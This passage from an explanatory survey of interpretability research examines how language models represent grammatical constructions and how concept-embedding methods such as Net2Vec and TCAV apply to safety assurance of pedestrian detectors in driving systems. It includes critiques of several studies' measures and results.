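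To test the networks on meaning, Weissweiler and colleagues gave them short texts to complete. One text begins with two comparative correlatives, which state that stronger people are faster and that weaker people are slower. The next sentence states that Terry is stronger than John, and the last compares Terry's speed with John's, with a blank for "faster" or "slower". The correct word is "faster". In separate tests, they reversed the order of the first two statements, or swapped "faster" and "slower" in them so that "slower" became correct.

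The networks had strong preferences for particular words. Exchanging the adjectives turned right answers into wrong ones, or the reverse, in 99.7% of cases for the base version of DeBERTa, so this network nearly always chose the same word either way. Weissweiler and colleagues tried to correct for this by dividing each word's probability by its average probability in texts that didn't determine the answer. The table shows the accuracy (%) without the correction and with its most successful version for RoBERTa, which uses texts where Terry and John differ in some unrelated property.

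| Network | Original text | Statements reversed | Adjectives exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, large | 36.9 → 44.0 | 67.1 → 64.5 | 36.5 → 44.4 |
| RoBERTa, large | 55.7 → 69.5 | 68.0 → 77.8 | 55.4 → 69.2 |
| DeBERTa, largest | 47.4 → 54.1 | 48.7 → 53.8 | 47.6 → 53.6 |

Weissweiler and colleagues conclude that no network was clearly better than guessing. That is fair for BERT and DeBERTa, but RoBERTa's corrected scores of 69% to 78% are well above 50%, and they come from a very large set of generated sentences. RoBERTa could still have reached these scores without using the meaning of the construction, by copying the adjective that came after "stronger" in the first statements. Asking how John compares with Terry would be a better test, because the right answer would then be "slower" and copying would give "faster".

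The result is now mainly of historical interest. *CxMP* (2026), a benchmark of minimal pairs for the meaning of constructions, shows that smaller models still do considerably worse on meaning than on grammatical form, but GPT-5 interprets most of the constructions correctly. Nobody outside OpenAI can apply the methods described here to GPT-5, because its activations aren't public.

### Grammar in sparse autoencoders

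DAS needs pairs for a construction that someone has chosen, whereas sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might reveal which grammatical patterns a network has features for. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes a study that found SAE features for six areas of language, from sounds to syntax and the use of language in context, and changed a model's output by altering some of them. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports features for grammatical concepts that are shared between very different languages.

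Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for features that signal a grammatical error. They tested six language models, including GPT-2 and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5, on the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP. For each phenomenon, they removed the features that were more active on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones. If these features detect errors, removing them should make ungrammatical sentences more probable while barely changing the probability of grammatical ones.

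Of the 78 combinations of model and phenomenon, 59 showed the expected rise for ungrammatical sentences, but grammatical sentences stayed stable in only 12. The effect was larger on ungrammatical sentences in 15. One combination, involving GPT-2, met all three conditions. Hardy and Padó conclude that information about errors can't be cleanly separated from information about sentences in general.

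However, their measure for the larger effect is flawed. It takes the log-probability of the ungrammatical sentence minus that of the grammatical one after the removal, but does not subtract the same difference before the removal. The table shows how this affects the results for three phenomena in GPT-2. The "before" values were calculated from the others by subtraction.

| Phenomenon | Change, ungrammatical | Change, grammatical | Difference before | Difference after | Condition met? |
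|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler and gap | +0.59 | +0.20 | −0.08 | +0.31 | yes |
| Determiner and noun ("these cats") | +0.19 | +0.05 | −0.66 | −0.52 | no |
| Words like "any" | +0.25 | +0.17 | +3.82 | +3.90 | yes |

For determiners, removing the features affected ungrammatical sentences about four times as much as grammatical ones, but the condition failed because GPT-2 still preferred the grammatical sentences. For words like "any", the two effects were similar, but the condition held because the ungrammatical sentences were already more probable before the removal. We can therefore learn little about the features from the count of 15. The other half of the negative result still holds, since removing the features usually disturbed grammatical sentences too.

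This result also concerns errors rather than constructions. A network could have a feature for "an object is missing" without one for "this sentence is wrong". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tested SAEs for features closer to constructions, which combine a word with its role, such as "actor" as the subject. An SAE trained with labels for these combinations had better features for them than an ordinary SAE. Ordinary SAEs aren't trained to divide sentences the way a linguist would, so the absence of a feature for a construction in one is weak evidence that the network lacks that feature.

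### A direction or a circuit

The best evidence for a single direction is that one learned from six constructions also works on the seventh. This shouldn't happen if each construction had its own unrelated code for a missing object. But the direction is different for each layer and word, and it also depends on whether the object is a person or a thing. It represents what the seven constructions have in common, so it can't represent any one of them.

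Kumon and Yanaka found that the directions also depend on the vocabulary. Directions that DAS learned from one set of words failed to generalise to sentences with other words and another template. Swapping whole activations gave consistent results on both sets. This comparison favours swapping, because swapping learns nothing and so can't overfit, and it copies the whole activation, including anything a single direction would miss. DAS didn't find a general direction from 200 training examples per construction, but more varied examples might reveal one.

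Their swaps also show how the information moves. Early layers process the filler. Three attention heads in the middle of the network, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, then carry the information to the verb, and later layers turn it into a prediction. Components that work together like this are called a circuit. The same heads mattered in all seven constructions, and the pattern held in a small set of naturally occurring sentences.

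To check the heads' role, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied their output by up to 1.5. The model's accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap pairs rose or, where it was already near its maximum, stayed the same. These pairs included sentences with displaced subjects, which weren't in the original experiment. Accuracy also rose on sentences where other nouns separate the verb from its subject. The circuit, like the learned direction, is therefore more general than any single construction. Kumon and Yanaka suspect that its heads connect distant parts of a sentence in general.

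Not every grammatical pattern has such a circuit. The word "any" needs a suitable context, such as a negation, a question or a condition. Kumon and Yanaka tested eight such contexts and found that the important components differed among them. They suggest that "any" depends on the meaning of its context as well as on sentence structure.

For displaced objects, a direction thus reasonably describes what the network stores at one word, if the training examples are varied enough. Explaining how "who" at the start affects the prediction after "liked" also requires the circuit. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions that the results of swapping depend on the choice of pairs and measure, and that they show a contribution to the output rather than the network's complete procedure.

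None of these swapping experiments included the comparative correlative or the caused-motion pattern, where a change in form should change the meaning. One test pair for caused motion could be "She sneezed the napkin off the table" and "She wanted the napkin off the table", each followed by "The napkin is now on the". Only the first should make "floor" more likely than "table". A swap between them would have to transfer the information that the napkin moved. A control that replaces "sneezed" with "knocked" could show how much of the effect comes from the verb alone.

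## Object detectors and driving systems, and the gap in scale

The experiments on displaced objects measured one output, the word after "liked", whereas an object detector in a driving system returns a list of boxes for each camera image, each with a class such as "pedestrian", a score and coordinates. A missed object can lead to a death, so a carmaker has to show that the risk is low enough.

Schwalbe's dissertation *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), written at the car supplier Continental, argues that assuring a detector's safety means checking concepts the detector doesn't output. For example, a parked car may hide all of a person except the face, and a detector whose activations contain no information about faces would probably miss that person. Pedestrians also often wait near street lights, so a detector that relies on the lights may miss people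 at a crossing without them.

### What changes from a photograph to a street

TCAV takes the derivative of a score, and a detector produces a separate score for every candidate box. Suppose a street scene contains two pedestrians, and a small step along the CAV for "leg" raises the nearer one's score by 0.6 and lowers the distant one's by 0.4. Summing the changes gives 0.2, which hides the drop in the distant pedestrian's score. Treating each box separately avoids this, but the most dangerous error, a missed pedestrian, leaves no box in the final output. Explaining the miss requires going back to a candidate that the detector discarded. If a box is in the wrong place, the derivative has to be taken of its coordinates instead of its score.

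Net2Vec, which looks for a concept at each position, doesn't need an output score. But it marks pixels rather than objects, so if two people overlap in the picture, their legs merge into one region. Schwalbe suggests training the concept model to mark the centre of each leg or eye instead. This works for eyes, but an arm has no obvious centre.

Objects in traffic also vary greatly in size. An activation in a convolutional network depends on a limited area of the picture, which may be smaller than the object. In a small network for traffic signs, an activation in the third layer covered at most 18 by 18 pixels, too little to distinguish a "3" from a "5". Schwalbe solved this by having the concept model combine a window of 4 by 3 neighbouring positions. But the right window size depends on the size of the object, and vectors from windows of different sizes can't be compared.

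The activations take a lot of memory. If a layer has 256 filters and a grid of 100 by 100 positions, a CAV for the whole layer has 2.56 million weights. In the review, Schwalbe notes that later versions of TCAV average the activations over all positions to save memory, which makes it hard to locate the concept. A Net2Vec vector for the same layer has only 256 weights, but the method first computes a threshold for each filter from its activations on all the training images. MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, has 118,287 training images, so this layer would produce about 300 billion activations.

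Driving systems also combine successive frames and several sensors. Lee and colleagues give the example of a person printed on a truck's advertisement, whom a network has to distinguish from a real pedestrian. In a single frame the two may look alike, but the printed person moves exactly as the truck does, and a laser scanner would measure a flat surface. A concept such as "printed figure" may therefore depend on several frames or on two sensors, and its examples would need labels in all of them. Lee and colleagues suggest separating the combined activations into a part for each sensor, and using regions that move together to find parts of objects without labels. They didn't test either idea.

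### Body parts in detectors

In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations Using Concept Embeddings*, a 2021 paper reprinted in the dissertation, Schwalbe used Net2Vec to study how three networks represent legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes. AlexNet and VGG16 are older image classifiers, and Mask R-CNN is a larger network that detects and outlines objects.

The original method performed poorly on parts of objects. Its average overlap with the correct outlines (shared area divided by combined area) was below 0.05. If a leg fills 5% of a picture, a mask covering the whole picture would score 0.05, so the concept model may have learned nothing.

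Schwalbe made several changes. Dropping the filter thresholds removed the memory problem and changed the results by less than 0.01%. A new loss replaced one whose weights had required statistics from the whole dataset:

loss = 1 − 2 Σ M·P / (Σ M + Σ P)

M is the correct mask, P is the prediction, and the sums run over all pixels. For a leg that fills 5% of the picture, marking the whole picture gives a loss of about 0.90, while marking only half of the leg gives 0.33. The loss therefore discourages the useless solution without any weights. A different optimiser, smaller batches and a learning rate ten times as high also helped. Five passes through the data were enough, compared with 30 in the original.

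MS COCO marks people's joints and eyes but doesn't outline body parts, so Schwalbe drew lines between joints for arms and legs and placed dots on eyes, wrists and ankles, scaling their width to the person's estimated height. The table gives the overlap for two detectors. These results come from later experiments that used a different loss. A pixel counts as part of the concept if its predicted value exceeds 0.5 or, in the "tuned" columns, a threshold chosen on validation data.

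| Concept | Mask R-CNN, 0.5 | Mask R-CNN, tuned | EfficientDet D1, 0.5 | EfficientDet D1, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.424 | 0.436 | 0.296 | 0.340 |
| Leg | 0.264 | 0.326 | 0.246 | 0.310 |
| Arm | 0.254 | 0.330 | 0.242 | 0.305 |
| Ankle | 0.132 | 0.210 | 0.059 | 0.142 |
| Wrist | 0.119 | 0.184 | 0.069 | 0.150 |

The lowest values are less bad than they seem. A dot 10 pixels wide covers about 0.05% of a 400 by 400 pixel picture, so even 0.059 is far better than marking everything. The labels are also rough, since a straight line between two joints only approximates the outline of an arm.

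In the 2021 experiments, Mask R-CNN did much better than AlexNet and VGG16, which had poor results for hands and feet. Net2Vec's problems with larger networks therefore came from its procedure, not from a lack of concepts in those networks. Schwalbe suggests that body parts may require larger networks. But Mask R-CNN was trained to detect people in MS COCO, which supplied the concept examples, whereas the other two were trained to classify pictures from ImageNet. The comparison can't separate the effect of size from those of task and data.

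Schwalbe also reports that the best layer for finding small parts tends to be earlier than the best layer for large ones. Early layers usually have finer grids, which would favour small parts even if every layer held the same information. The pattern also isn't consistent, since in both detectors the best layer for wrists was later than the one for legs.

### Near and distant pedestrians

A detector that represents the legs of near and distant people differently might work well for one group and badly for the other. To check for this, Schwalbe estimated people's height in pixels from the distances between their joints and sorted them into size groups. Concept models trained on people of all sizes showed no bias towards one group beyond what the overlap measure would cause by penalising errors on small objects more heavily.

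Training a separate concept model for each size group often did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse. In the best layers, the vectors for single groups had cosine similarities above 0.7 with the vector for all sizes, and the vectors for distant people deviated the most. Schwalbe concludes that the networks represent body parts mostly independently of size. But a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and some similarity was inevitable because the training data for all sizes included each group's data. The shared vector's good results across groups are better evidence for this conclusion.

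Another check compared the vectors of different body parts. The vectors for arms and hands were similar, as were those for legs and feet, while the vectors for eyes differed most from the rest. This agrees with common sense, but some of the similarity may come from the labels. The line that labels a leg ends at the ankle, where the dot for the foot is, so the two concept models partly learned from the same pixels.

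Two further detectors, both using a design called SSD, are closer to driving. One was trained on real traffic scenes recorded by Audi, the other on computer-generated ones. Schwalbe trained concept models for both on about 19,000 MS COCO pictures and takes the results as a sign that a better detector also has better concepts. But the published numbers, as labelled, show the opposite. The overlap for legs is 0.28 in the detector trained on generated scenes and 0.20 in the one trained on real scenes, and the other five concepts show the same order. Yet according to the caption, the detector trained on real scenes has about 1.5 times the detection performance of the other. Either the labels are swapped, or the better detector has the worse concepts.

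### Comparing concepts with the detector's answer

These experiments show that the detectors contain information about body parts, but not that they use it. Schwalbe's use of concept models doesn't depend on whether the detectors use this information. It compares what the concept models find inside the network with the network's output, using rules such as "an eye usually belongs to a person or an animal".

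The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. If a and b are the truth values of two statements, then

not a = 1 − a, and a or b = a + b − ab

The rule "if there is an eye, there is a person" is equivalent to "there is no eye, or there is a person". Suppose the concept model gives "eye" a value of 0.9 at some position, but the detector gives "person" only 0.2 there. The rule then has a truth value of 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28. If the detector gave "person" 0.95 instead, the truth value would be about 0.96. A low value can trigger a warning while the car is driving, without any change to the detector.

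The rule can also catch pedestrians the detector missed, because it applies to a position whether or not the detector has drawn a box there. Schwalbe reports that such rules uncovered a substantial share of a network's errors. A warning may be wrong because the concept model has mistaken something else for an eye or because the eye is on a poster. And if the detector's activations contain no trace of the hidden face, the concept model can't find it either.

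### One vector for each picture

Such a warning system needs reliable concept vectors, but two training runs for the same concept can give noticeably different ones. Schwalbe therefore averages the vectors from several runs, after scaling each to the same length so that an overconfident model doesn't dominate the average. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023) examines the problem in classifiers and detectors. Vectors with fewer dimensions were more stable, which favours methods that combine activations over positions. Gradients are less stable in early layers, so the paper recommends smoothing them there before using them to judge a concept's importance.

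Vectors may also vary because the network has no single direction for the concept. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, point out that a network might represent near and distant cars differently, or represent some trucks the same way as cars. A single vector for "car" would hide both. They therefore compute a separate vector for each concept in each picture and study how these vectors are distributed.

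As in Net2Vec, each vector has one weight per filter. The weighted activations give each pixel of a 100 by 100 grid a value P between 0 and 1. If c is 1 inside the concept's outline and 0 outside, training minimises

loss = − average of [ α P c + (1 − α)(1 − P)(1 − c) ]

where α is the share of the picture outside the outline. For a car that covers 400 of the 10,000 pixels, α is 0.96. The 400 car pixels then have a total weight of 384, and so do the 9,600 others, which stops the background from dominating. The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, without which training would reward wrong masks.

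Mikriukov and colleagues tested six networks on 19 categories of people, vehicles and animals, using 2,382 pictures from MS COCO. They added 165 pictures of capybaras, an animal absent from the networks' training. For the transformers, they arranged the tokens in a grid according to their original positions. They couldn't do this in the later part of DETR, a transformer that detects objects, because the vectors there stand for possible objects instead of positions. They had to leave that part out, although it produces the boxes around detected objects.

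The results depended heavily on the starting weights. When all weights started at one, 96.6% of the vectors failed completely in one layer of DETR. Starting at zero worked better for most networks. The average overlap with the outlines was then between 0.55 and 0.70 in the detector YOLOv5, depending on the layer, and similar in the two small classifiers. These values aren't comparable with those for body parts, because each vector was tested on the picture it had learned from. Mikriukov and colleagues argue that a linear model is too simple to overfit here. That is doubtful for layers with more filters than grid positions, where a good fit is weak evidence about the concept, as it was for the composer classifier's CAVs.

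Checking whether vectors from different pictures resemble each other is more informative. Mikriukov and colleagues repeatedly merge the most similar groups of vectors until one tree contains them all. Then they work down from the top, keeping a group if more than 80% of its vectors belong to one concept or if it contains less than 5% of all vectors, and splitting it otherwise. For example, they would split a large group with 70% cars, 20% trucks and 10% buses.

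In an early transformer layer of DETR, one group of vectors mixed bicycles with motorcycles and another mixed capybaras with bears. The vectors for cars, buses and trucks also overlapped. Several networks had separate groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. When Mikriukov and colleagues averaged the vectors in each group, the averages outlined concepts slightly but consistently better than a single vector for the whole concept.

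The groups for distance don't necessarily contradict the finding that body parts are represented independently of size, because vectors 45 degrees apart can still fall into separate groups. The two methods also measure different things. A vector learned from one picture only has to separate the car from the background of that picture, and near and distant cars tend to have different backgrounds. Mikriukov and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it can reveal when a network relies on the background. But a group may then reflect the kind of scene rather than the kind of car. They set the cut-off for the "car" groups by hand, so the number of groups isn't a result.

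Overlap between concepts can also come from the labels rather than the network. Mikriukov and colleagues found that labelling errors were a prominent cause, since one vehicle may be labelled both "car" and "truck" and then yields two nearly identical vectors. Their separation score is very sensitive to such errors because it uses the smallest distance between any two vectors of different concepts, so a single vehicle with both labels could reduce it almost to zero.

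Developers can use the vectors in debugging to find pictures that are unusual for their concept, where the network may be more likely to fail. But most of the concepts, such as "car" and "person", are classes that the detectors already output, so the method shows more about how a detector arranges its own classes than about which other concepts it has. It also doesn't test whether any predicted box depends on these vectors.

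### How large the networks are

The table compares the sizes of some of the networks discussed so far. Parameters are the numbers a network learns in training, and width is the number of activations per token or frame.

| Network | Input in the study | Published size |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, MobileNetV3, YOLOv5 | single pictures | 5.3, 5.5 and 7.2 million parameters |
| SWIN, DETR, ViT (transformers) | single pictures | 28.3, 41.0 and 86.6 million parameters |
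| VideoMAE, as studied by Kowal and colleagues | short clips | 12 layers |
| V-JEPA 2 | short clips | 24 to 40 layers |
| Whisper-small and HuBERT-base | speech and other sounds | 12 encoder layers, width 768 |
| Whisper large-v3 | speech and other sounds | 32 encoder layers, width 1,280 |
| BERT and its relatives in ConceptX | sentences | 12 layers |
| Pythia | short sentences | up to 6.9 billion parameters |
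| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | stories, emails and conversations | not published |

For text, the gap that Schwalbe described in 2022 has largely closed. Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for emotions in a commercial model and used them to change its behaviour. AI companies have also trained sparse autoencoders on frontier language models. Independent researchers, who have no access to those models' activations, use open models such as Gemma 2, Llama and Pythia.

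The method also matters. Averaging the activations of 205,000 stories only requires a running total for each emotion, whereas Net2Vec's thresholds required all the activations at once. A larger model needs more computation to process each story, but the averaging hardly gets more complicated. Labels are also easier to get for text, since a language model can write stories about fear but can't easily supply street scenes with every leg outlined.

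Speech is in between. Most of the detailed work on phonemes and vowels used base-size networks, but steering against hallucinations also worked in Whisper large-v3, which people use for everyday transcription. In video, the largest V-JEPA 2 has 40 layers, but the best evidence that a network uses movement features comes from the much smaller VideoMAE.

The gap remains widest in driving, and the number of parameters is only part of it. The largest detector in Mikriukov and colleagues' study, DETR, has 41 million parameters, and all the detectors in these experiments process one picture at a time. A driving system has to follow a pedestrian across frames and cameras and decide whether to brake. Carmakers rarely publish the size of their driving networks, so outsiders can't say how much larger they are. Even for a driving network the size of DETR, the methods would need concepts such as "about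 to step onto the road", which no single picture can fully show, and a test of whether the decision to brake depends on them.
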